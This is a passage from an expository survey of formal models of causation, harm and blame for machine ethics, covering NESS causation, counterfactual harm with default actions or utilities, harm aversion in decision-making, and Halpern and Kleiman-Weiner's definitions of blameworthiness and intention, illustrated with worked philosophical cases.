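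Under the but-for test, neither factory is a cause in either case. In the first case, leaving out the speaker factory only delays the harm by one step. If the modeller had recorded the harm as "no water by step 3", starting speaker production would have been a but-for cause.

A do-no-harm principle that forbids any action that is a NESS cause of harm would forbid the medicine factory to start at step 0 but permit it to start at step 1, when the speaker factory's waste is already on its way to the lake. That difference in timing seems a small basis for a verdict about life-saving medicine. Sarmiento and colleagues treat the causal finding as one input and say that the value of the products, the jobs and whether a factory has permission to discharge can also affect permissibility. Their model records only whether the lake's pollution is above the threshold. In the story, the second factory's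 waste raises it to twice the threshold, which could count against that factory.

### Omissions and prevented events

A missing safeguard is often part of a sufficient set. The action language therefore gives every fact a negation and traces the causes of both in the same way. If someone had sabotaged the treatment plant in the second case, that person would also have been a cause of the harm.

Tracing why an event failed to occur is harder. In the spoiled-medicine plan, the patient was ill from the start, so his illness at the end traces directly back to the initial state. By spoiling the medicine, the agent prevented a cure. This act is not a NESS cause in this formalisation, although it is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. Sarmiento and colleagues say that ethical reasoning seems to need a relation of prevention, which they leave to future work.

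The group already had such a relation in an earlier model. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, distinguish four relations between an event and an outcome:

| Outcome | The event brings it about | The event stops it |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic event | causes | prevents |
| Someone's action or omission | enables | excludes |

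An event prevents an automatic event if it removes one of that event's conditions, all the other conditions hold, and the automatic event does not occur. Stopping a car prevents a collision only if there was somebody on the road to hit. By this definition, spoiling the medicine and then handing it over prevents the cure.

The second row exists because other people choose what they do. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Among legal philosophers, John Gardner thinks an accomplice also causes the wrong, but Michael Moore disagrees. Berreby and colleagues can represent Gardner's view by adding one rule that lets causation pass through an enabled action.

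On this account, an omission is an event tied to a particular action. It occurs when the agent could have performed the action but didn't, so a person who stands still omits many actions at once. An omission changes nothing in the world, but for causal purposes it has the opposite effects to the action. Omitting to turn off a light causes it to stay on. In the switch story, a bystander who leaves the lever alone causes the five deaths. HERA, by contrast, never counts doing nothing as a cause.

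Once they have found a causal link, Berreby and colleagues examine what else could have happened. The program builds a tree of alternative histories, with a branch for each choice the agents could have made, and checks four properties:

- **Counterfactual validity:** the outcome disappears if one reverses this choice and keeps the other choices as they were, as far as they remain possible.
- **Cruciality:** without this choice, no combination of later choices could have produced the outcome.
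- **Extrinsic necessity:** without this choice, the outcome would have happened whatever anyone did.
- **Elicited necessity:** after this choice, nobody could stop the outcome.

A cook lights an oven and leaves, and a fire starts. Lighting the oven makes the fire unavoidable if nobody else can get into the kitchen, but not if a baker is due on the next shift and fails to appear. Berreby and colleagues think that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility and that the other three properties tend to increase it.

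The paper raises a concern about the excuse that extrinsic necessity seems to offer. A gangster who kills on his boss's orders might say that another member of the gang would have done it, but the paper still counts him as guilty of murder. Its definition of extrinsic necessity is stricter than this example suggests. The definition covers every choice that anyone could make, and the other gangsters could have refused, so the death was not extrinsically necessary. The excuse would succeed only if the modeller described the other gangsters as automatic events, as the modeller of Shooting Match described Barney.

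The 2018 model doesn't handle preemption, which its authors also left for later. Its code treats an event as a cause of every listed effect that holds afterwards, even one that already held. The late medicine factory would therefore count as a cause of the water plant's failure unless the modeller stopped automatic events from repeating. The 2022 program corrects this by recording actual effects, but it lacks the 2018 model's relation of prevention, which a check for harm also needs.

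### Is "sufficient" well defined?

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test looks formal but never defines when a set of events is sufficient for an outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* repeats the objection. If a woman drinks poison and someone shoots her dead before it works, the test seems to count the poisoning as a cause, because poison is normally sufficient for death. A defender can reply that a sufficient set must also include her being alive when the poison takes effect, and she was not. Both papers accept that this fact is critical but say it is unclear how it helps under the most obvious definitions of "sufficient".

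One answer is to define the poison in the action language as killing when it is in the body and the victim is alive. After the shot this condition is false, so the poison never acts, and only the shot is a cause. Even a modeller who forgot the condition would get the right result, because poison has no actual effect on the life of someone who is already dead.

The test needs a definition of "sufficient", and others have supplied several using structural causal models. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defines when a set of conditions is sufficient within a causal law, then requires that the set no longer be sufficient without the cause. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions of actual cause, and recommends one.

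The test may also count too many events as causes. Suppose someone closes another switch after the shock has begun. Under the 2022 definition, closing it is a cause of the person still being shocked at the next step, although it makes no difference. Sarmiento and colleagues consider a similar doubt about switch 3, which closed after switch 2. They answer that both closings are causes and that their order matters only for responsibility.

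This answer relies on Wright's three-stage account of legal liability, in which a court asks whether the conduct was wrongful, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or remove liability. Only the second stage is purely factual. This division makes sense for a court because the court goes on to the third stage. A planner that forbids every action on the list of causes has no third stage, so it would treat the person who closed the useless switch like the person who turned on the power.

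Sarmiento and colleagues prefer NESS to the Halpern-Pearl definition because Halpern-Pearl holds facts fixed in combinations that the model's own equations rule out. They quote a lecture in which Halpern said of holding fixed that Billy's rock does not hit, "I am sort of violating the way the world works." NESS avoids such combinations but still involves some imagined changes. To decide whether each of several simultaneous events was needed, NESS compares the actual state with the state that fewer of them would have produced.

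### Causes in a history of actions

The *situation calculus* is a logic in which each situation represents a whole history of actions. In 2018, Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski proposed a definition of cause for such histories, and most later work on causation in this logic builds on it. The *primary cause* is the action that made the effect permanently true. Earlier actions are also causes if they made the primary cause possible or created the conditions under which it had the effect. One finds them by repeating the search, this time taking as the effect that the primary cause is possible and would bring about the original effect.

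If the factories' actions pollute the lake directly, this method gives the same result as NESS when the speaker factory starts first. Liu and Belle's definition, which removes an initial stretch of the history, counts both factories together as the cause. They prove that the cause under their definition always includes every action that Batusov and Soutchanski's method finds. Neither definition covers the case where the factories start at the same time, because both assume that actions happen one at a time.

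These definitions also assume that an action has one predictable result. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, drop this assumption. In their example, a robot sends a message, moves through two risky places, and then reaches safety. Entering either risky place may make it vulnerable. Afterwards the robot is vulnerable, but nobody knows which move made it so.

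An action *certainly causes* an effect if it is a cause in every possible history that ends with the effect, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one. The robot's two risky moves allow four histories, and the robot ends up vulnerable in three. In two of these, the first move made it vulnerable. In the third, the second move did, but the robot could make that move only from the first risky place. The first move is therefore a cause in all three histories and certainly caused the vulnerability. The second is a cause in only one, so it possibly caused the vulnerability.

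"Certainly" here does not describe how likely the harm was beforehand. If each risky move had a 1% chance of making the robot vulnerable, the first would still be a certain cause whenever the robot turned out to be vulnerable. The number of histories can double with every uncertain action. To avoid listing them all, Khan and colleagues rewrite a question about a sequence of actions as one about a sequence with one fewer action, although the rewritten formulas can become long.

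Continuous change raises a different problem, because an effect may appear long after the action that led to it. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* uses the example of a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. At second 5 a pipe ruptures, and the core starts warming by 35 degrees a second. At second 15, when the core is at 300 degrees, the cooling system also fails, and the rate rises to 100 degrees a second. Somebody measures the radiation at second 20, the core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22, and somebody repairs the pipe at second 26.

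The radiation measurement was the last action before the core reached 1,000 degrees, but it did not affect the temperature. Under the definition, the primary cause is instead the action that created the conditions for the temperature to cross that threshold. Those conditions were a ruptured pipe and failed cooling, and the cooling failure completed them, so it is the primary cause.

At second 26, the core would have been at only 555 degrees without the rupture and 685 without the cooling failure. Both events are therefore but-for causes of the core's being above 1,000 degrees at that time, but only the cooling failure is a primary cause. The paper leaves secondary causes aside, so a moral test based on it alone would overlook whoever broke the pipe.

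The paper also corrects the but-for test. It replaces the primary cause, and any events whose contribution that cause preempted, with actions that do nothing. It then checks that the outcome no longer occurs or that the remaining sequence has become impossible. In a continuous world, a preempted event can come before the cause. For example, if nobody had repaired the pipe, the rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, but the cooling failure ten seconds after the rupture brought it there sooner.

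### One causal model, several moral theories

A causal model can supply the facts for several moral theories at once. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) test this on a version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, and his Falangist interrogators want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house. He first lies that Ramon is in Madrid. When they press him again, he says Ramon is in the cemetery, which he also believes is false. Ramon happens to be there, and the Falangists kill him.

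The program applies one set of causal rules twice, first to what Pablo believes and then to what is true. The interrogators search any place they find credible, kill Ramon if he is there, and otherwise punish Pablo unless he has escaped. Pablo expects that they will go to Madrid and give him a chance to escape. In fact they do not find Madrid credible. A killing counts −4 and a punishment −3, which gives these totals:

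| Pablo's reply | Total he expects | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, then escape if possible | 0 | −3 |
| The cemetery | −3 | −4 |
| The family's house | −4 | −3 |
| Silence | −3 | −3 |

The moral theories use these results differently. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The program's Kantian theory has two absolute duties, to be honest and not to enable a killing. It forbids both lies because Pablo believes neither statement, while silence violates neither duty.

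Benjamin Constant, whom Kant was arguing against, thought that people can lose their right to the truth. The program has two versions of his view, and each permits both lies. One excuses a lie to a murderer, and the other excuses a lie if the speaker expects honesty to turn out worse.

A consequentialist who judges by what Pablo expects permits only the Madrid lie followed by an escape. If we judge each statement separately and ignore silence and escape, this theory permits both lies. A consequentialist who judges by what actually happens permits the Madrid lie and forbids the cemetery lie. The totals above show that, by this standard, the Madrid lie is no better than silence.

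Icard and colleagues can change a verdict by changing only the facts of the situation. Suppose the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The first version of Constant's view now forbids the lie about the cemetery, because the friend still has a right to the truth. The second version permits the lie, because Pablo expects telling the truth to lead to Ramon's death.

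This model derives consequences, but it does not trace causes as the 2022 program does. Its killing event has slots for the killer, the informer and the victim, so the modeller has written Pablo's contribution into the description of the killing. The model also treats the killing as an automatic reaction to Pablo's words, whereas Berreby and colleagues would say he enabled it. The shortcut works only while there is one informer. If a second prisoner also named the cemetery, the rules would derive two killings of the same man, with a total of −8.

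## Measuring harm against a default action

Tracing causes shows who contributed to a harm, but a planner choosing between two risky drugs also needs to know how much harm each would do. The usual starting point is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it.

This leaves open what the agent would have done instead. In *Counterfactual harm*, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson specify this with a *default action*, chosen by whoever asks whether there was harm. The default might be a placebo when assessing a new medicine, or the standard treatment when assessing a charge of negligence.

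### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Let $a$ be the action, $y$ its outcome, $U$ the person's utility and $\bar a$ the default action. Leaving out background conditions, the harm done is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default would have produced. The formula weights each such outcome $y^*$ by its probability given what actually happened, and counts only the outcomes that would have been better. Averaging over $y$ gives the expected harm before anyone acts. The formula for expected benefit is the same, with the two utilities swapped.

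Suppose a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and leaves the rest as they were. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Survival counts 1, death counts 0, and the default is no treatment. If a patient's reaction to the drugs is independent of whether they would have recovered anyway, 100 patients divide as follows:

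| Untreated, the patient would | With treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| live | lives | 50 | 40 |
| live | dies | 0 | 10 |
| die | lives | 30 | 40 |
| die | dies | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients, but the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A planner that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, although the researchers say doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

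They represent the doctors' preference by subtracting a penalty for harm $h$ from the utility, giving $V = U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Each unit of harm must now be offset by $1 + \lambda$ units of benefit. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

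Penalising risk and penalising harm can lead to different actions. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and finds a trade that would add a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It rescales or cancels the investment instead, because it treats losses caused by the market the same as losses it causes. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by twenty.

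The harm figures depend on facts that a clinical trial can't reveal. If everyone with the allergy would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If they would all have recovered, it would harm 20 patients in 100. Survival in a trial would be 80% in both cases, so computing harm requires a causal model or an assumption in its place.

### A default for the outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* $d$, the level of well-being that the person could expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

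1. The person's utility is below $d$.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses Halpern's definition of cause, which allows one to hold other facts at their actual values. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, with no other facts held fixed, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, measures the amount of harm. If $o$ is the actual outcome, the harm is the largest value of $\min(d, u(o')) - u(o)$ over all better alternatives $o'$, or zero if that value is negative. If a 20% tip is customary, a waiter who gets nothing suffers a harm of 0.2, even if the customer could have left more.

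Beckers and colleagues criticise the use of default actions with the case of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the illness. The obvious default action is to prescribe that drug, so the doctor's action is compared with itself and counts as harmless, yet the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that anyone who wants to know whether the drug did harm should compare it with no treatment. That answers the example, but it means the baseline has to change with the question.

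They give their own counterexample, in which a soldier is drowning and his officer, who ought to help, stays on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the default action is to attempt a rescue, the officer counts as having done no harm, because the soldier would have died anyway.

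Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer did harm the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer attempted a rescue, then neither fires and the soldier lives. The harm is also strict, because a rescue attempt would not have made things worse.

As with Halpern's railway switch, the result depends on the choice of variables. If a single variable records which sharpshooter fires, the officer's inaction is not a cause of the death, and both accounts imply that he did no harm.

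### Golf clubs, robbers and a merciful shot

Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so the simple comparative account implies that she harmed him, although she only failed to benefit him. If the default action is to give nothing, the harm is zero. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues get matching verdicts by adjusting the default utility, which is higher for a caddie whose employer has bought him clubs every season than for a stranger who has no reason to expect a set.

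Default utilities and default actions can lead to different conclusions when more than one person affects the outcome. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice could give him one but doesn't, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice also harmed Bob, because she could have prevented the robbery. The default utility is set for the victim and applies to everyone who affected the outcome, whereas each agent can have their own default action. Default actions seem better here, because Eve owed it to Bob not to rob him, but Alice did not owe him a golf club.

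Three further cases involve an act that forestalls someone else's:

- **Two robbers.** Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. Eve would have stolen them a moment later.
- **Lesser theft.** Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing both.
- **Merciful shot.** Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies without pain.

The *total harm* compares Bob's outcome with what would have happened if Alice had not acted. The *direct harm* ignores any effect her act has through Eve, so it holds fixed that Eve did nothing. In the last case, survival has a value of 2, a painless death 1, and death by torture 0.

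| Case | Actual outcome | Without Alice's act | Without it, Eve still inactive | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robbers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser theft | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Merciful shot | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the thefts and total harm for the shot, because Alice fired to spare Bob the torture. The lesser theft and the merciful shot have the same causal model and the same numbers, so which path they count depends on her reason for acting.

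Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result, but their own definition allows similar freedom in choosing the default. With a default utility of 2, Alice harms Bob in both cases but does not strictly harm him in either. To conclude that she harms him in the other case but not in the shooting, the modeller has to lower the default for the shooting to the value of a painless death. Beckers and colleagues accept that the verdict can depend on the default in this way, and they treat disagreement about whether euthanasia harms a patient as disagreement about the default.

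Whether a harm is strict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In the main example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its own driver. Doing nothing would have injured him more, so the manufacturer can say the swerve was harmful but not strictly harmful. The driver says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the model makes the harm strict.

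### How much depends on the default

The two treatments show the effect of changing only the default. Each number below is the expected harm of the row's option when the column's option is the default, calculated from Richens and colleagues' causal model.

| Option taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
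| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

A passer-by whose default is to do nothing causes no harm by leaving the patient untreated, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 causes an expected harm of 0.30 by doing the same. Treatment 1 looks safer than treatment 2 only when both are compared with no treatment. When they are compared with each other, they are equally harmful. *Quantifying Harm* considers every alternative, so it counts treatment 1 as harmful because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2.

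Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and compare the choice to picking the control group in a trial. This is a major limitation for a test of permissibility, because the modeller has to know what the agent owes people before the formula can measure any harm. For example, the clerk's default is to hand over the clubs because Bob has paid for them.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

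In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a case with three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The table's last three columns give expected utilities on different scales.

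| Option | Outcomes | Scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Scale 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Scale 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

One version of counterfactual harm counts the patients who do worse than they would have done on the current option. Suppose doctors switch whenever the change benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics benefits between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so they switch. (These figures are ranges because no trial shows the same patient's outcome under both options.) Moving from strong to weak antibiotics also benefits between 1/2 and 2/3, so they switch again. But weak antibiotics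 harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so the rule that allowed both switches would reject a direct switch from no treatment to weak antibiotics.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current one. Each option then has a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. But the ranking depends heavily on the scale. The second scale ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the third reverses the order. Their measure also loses the distinction that motivated counterfactual harm, because it can't distinguish between two treatments that each save 80 patients in 100.

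The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Measuring harm in units of utility, as Richens and colleagues do, removes the problem. Suppose a planner switches only if the expected gain in utility is more than $\lambda$ times the expected harm. For options $a$, $b$ and $c$, every patient satisfies

$$\max(0, U_a - U_c) \leq \max(0, U_a - U_b) + \max(0, U_b - U_c)$$

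The harm of switching directly from $a$ to $c$ is therefore at most the sum of the harms of the two smaller switches, while its gain equals the sum of their gains. If both smaller switches pass, the direct switch also passes.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give a more general reply to Sawant and Stensrud. They define preferences over everything that would happen under each option, instead of over the actual outcome alone. On this larger space, maximising an expected utility that includes counterfactual outcomes satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Sawant and Stensrud translate the preferences back into a ranking of actual outcomes that depends on which options are available, and this ranking can be circular. A second, "context-dependent" translation always gives a transitive ranking.

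Consistent preferences can still lead to strange choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine a player who must choose between a default gun that kills with probability 1/6 and another that kills with probability 1/7, with independent outcomes. Switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills a player who would have lived with probability 5/42. If harm counts twice as much as benefit, the player should keep the more dangerous gun. With the penalty of Richens and colleagues, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 leads to the same choice.

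Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest calculating each gun's survival probability first and applying the extra weight for harm only to the difference between the probabilities, which favors switching. They would keep the original calculation for a choice between two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, where switching would sacrifice particular patients.

Koch and colleagues answer that the roulette advice looks reasonable if the same numbers are applied to cash bail. A judge who imposes bail prevents some rearrests and causes others, and may care more about the ones bail causes. But this example doesn't settle the question, because bail can also put people in jail before trial, which is bad in itself, and an ordinary utility function can include that harm.

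### Several decisions in a row

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to an agent that learns from repeated decisions. In its opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the average harm rate to a quarter.

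Their method subtracts a penalty at each step, proportional to the estimated probability that the chosen action has a worse outcome than a reference action. On a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, one setting of the penalty reduced the harm rate from 0.27 to 0.08 and the average outcome from 6.1 to 5.1. These harm rates depend on an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments, which no data can confirm. When they repeated the analysis with several values of this correlation, the harm rate at that penalty stayed between 0.08 and 0.11.

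The method compares immediate outcomes from whatever state the agent has reached, so it can miss harm that builds up over a plan. For example, if the agent puts arsenic and then cyanide into a cup, and the reference action is "add nothing", neither step incurs a harm penalty. Adding arsenic has no immediate effect on the victim, and adding cyanide makes no difference because the cup is already deadly. Yet the victim dies under the whole plan and would have lived if the agent had done nothing. The death would still lower the total outcome, so the learner has some reason to avoid it, but no more than if the victim had died of natural causes.

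*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer can infer only a range for how much harm an AI system expects to do from its behaviour, even if the system maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of each decision. For either of the two treatments, knowing only that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% survive with it, an observer can conclude that the expected harm lies between 0 and 0.2. Two systems could therefore prescribe the same drug, one expecting it to kill nobody who would have lived without it and the other expecting it to kill one in five of all patients treated, who would otherwise have lived. The formula printed in the paper appears to contain a slip, since it bounds the chance of surviving under both options.

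### Doing the default or skipping the action

The no-harm test compares a plan with many shortened versions of itself, whereas the default method compares it with a single alternative. If the default is to do nothing, any harmful fact that this method attributes to the plan also makes the plan fail the no-harm test, because one of the shortened versions leaves out every action. The results differ more when the agent has a duty to act. The table applies three baselines to a case involving a nurse, a patient and the medicine that would cure him.

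| Nurse's plan | No-harm test | Default: do nothing | Default: give the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil the medicine, then give it | fails | no harm | harm |
| Spoil the medicine and keep it | passes | no harm | harm |
| Do nothing | passes | no harm | harm |
| Give the good medicine | passes | no harm | no harm |

Only the last baseline detects harm when the nurse spoils the medicine and keeps it, or stays away. It also takes little computation, since the program runs two plans instead of up to $2^n$. But if the same default were applied to a visitor walking past the cupboard, it would count the visitor's failure to hand over the medicine as harm. Somebody therefore has to write a default for each role and situation, a judgment that leaving actions out doesn't require.

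Measuring the amount of harm also lets a planner weigh harm against benefit. In the switch story, pulling the lever lowers the one man's value from 1 to −1, a harm of 2, and gives the other five a total benefit of 10. If a planner with harm aversion $\lambda$ adds up the harms to different people, it scores pulling at $4 - 2\lambda$ and doing nothing at −4, so it pulls whenever $\lambda$ is below 4. Beckers and colleagues warn that adding up harms across people is not always appropriate. Here, the sum gives pushing the man off the footbridge the same score as pulling the lever.

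If the default is not shooting, the measure misses the murder in Shooting Match, just as the no-harm test does. Direct harm includes the murder, but it also includes the field that the firefighters burnt, unless the modeller decides that total harm is the right measure for them, as with Alice's merciful shot.

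## The agent's intention and blame

Most of the tests so far judge a plan by what it does in the world as the modeller describes it. Judging the agent also requires knowing what the agent believed and wanted.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner analyze moral responsibility in terms of causation, blameworthiness and intention. For causation they use Halpern's definition of actual cause. Blameworthiness and intention depend on the agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of a probability distribution and a utility function. The distribution covers causal models and contexts, and represents the agent's beliefs before acting about how the world might work. The utility function measures how much the agent would like each complete outcome.

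### Degrees of blame

Let $a$ be the action that the agent performed, $a'$ an alternative, and $\varphi$ a bad outcome. $P_a(\varphi)$ is the probability that $a$ results in $\varphi$. The amount by which $a'$ would have lowered the chance of the outcome is

$$\delta = \max(0,\ P_a(\varphi) - P_{a'}(\varphi))$$

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce this amount if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

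$$db_N(a, a', \varphi) = \delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(0,\ c(a') - c(a))}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action to the agent, such as effort, danger or distress. The modeller chooses $N$, which must be larger than any of the costs. The larger $N$ is, the less a high cost reduces blame. The *degree of blameworthiness* of $a$ for $\varphi$ is the highest value over all alternatives to $a$.

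In one example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot help five of them, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling has no cost, an agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. If pulling would break the agent's arm, at a cost of 4, and $N$ is 10, the degree for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.48. If pulling would kill the agent, the modeller can set $N$ just above the cost of the agent's death, which brings the degree close to zero.

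The formula covers one outcome at a time, so a high degree does not show that the agent acted wrongly. In the switch story, if costs are ignored, the bystander has degree 1 for the one man's death if he pulls the switch and degree 1 for the deaths of the five if he does nothing.

The modeller can use the probabilities that the agent should have had instead of the agent's own. Someone who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not let that estimate reduce the blame. This approach accounts for negligence, but the modeller must first decide what a person in that position ought to know.

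### When the plan and the agent get different verdicts

*Ignorance and Blame* (Miller, 2019) describes two hosts who put arsenic in a guest's tea. Someone has secretly replaced the first host's sugar with arsenic. The second host keeps sugar and arsenic on the same shelf in unlabelled jars. We can add a third host who tries to kill the guest with arsenic, but somebody has swapped it for sugar.

All three hosts have the same plan, which is to put a spoonful from the jar into the tea and serve it. The guest then drinks the tea, which is an exogenous event, and the harmful fact is that the guest is dead. The hosts would lose nothing by serving the tea plain. Suppose a careful person in the second host's position would have put the chance of picking the arsenic at one half.

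| Host | In the jar | No-harm test | Degree of blameworthiness for a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim of a secret swap | arsenic | fails | about 0 |
| Keeps unlabelled jars | arsenic | fails | 0.5 |
| Would-be poisoner | sugar | passes | 1 |

The first host is blameless despite having an impermissible plan. The third has a permissible plan but is fully blameworthy, although nobody died. The formula allows this because it uses only what the agent could expect beforehand. This also fits a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pamela Hieronymi, on which blaming someone means judging that they have shown ill will. The third host has shown as much ill will as a successful poisoner. Whether he deserves the same punishment is a separate question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, in which people judged wrongness largely by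 the agent's state of mind, but judged punishment by the actual result as well.

In the table, the no-harm test uses the true contents of the jar. A planner that checks its own plan has only its description of the world. If that description wrongly puts sugar in the first host's jar, the plan passes the test, but the guest still dies.

### What the agent was trying to bring about

Roughly, an agent intends to affect something if the agent would have had no reason to act once that thing was settled. Let $O$ be the variables in question. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ satisfies

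$$EU(a) \leq \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \text{ with } O' \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it})$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. $EU$ is expected utility, and $REF(a)$ is a set of alternatives chosen by the modeller. The agent intends a particular result if it is also the best of the values of $O$ that the agent thinks $a$ might produce.

The definition needs the larger set $O'$ because people can act for several reasons at once. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Prison would reduce his utility by 200 units, and suppose that planting the bomb carries a 10% risk of prison. In one version he gains 100 units if Rufus dies and doesn't care about Sibella, and in the other he gains 50 for each death.

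| What happens | Utility if he wants only Rufus dead | Utility if he wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| He plants the bomb | 80 | 80 |
| He does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| He does nothing, Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 |
| He does nothing, Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 |
| He does nothing, both die anyway | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to make the bomb pointless, so Louis intends that death but not Sibella's. In the second, the bomb is pointless only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends both. A test that guaranteed only one death at a time would imply that he intended neither in the second version.

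In the best-known case about Louis, which comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better. Suppose Louis values his uncle's death at 100 and a stranger's at −200, and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pedestrian is his uncle. Hitting the pedestrian then has an expected value of almost exactly −200 for him, compared with 0 for missing. He therefore did not intend to hit the pedestrian, and so did not intend to kill his uncle by hitting him.

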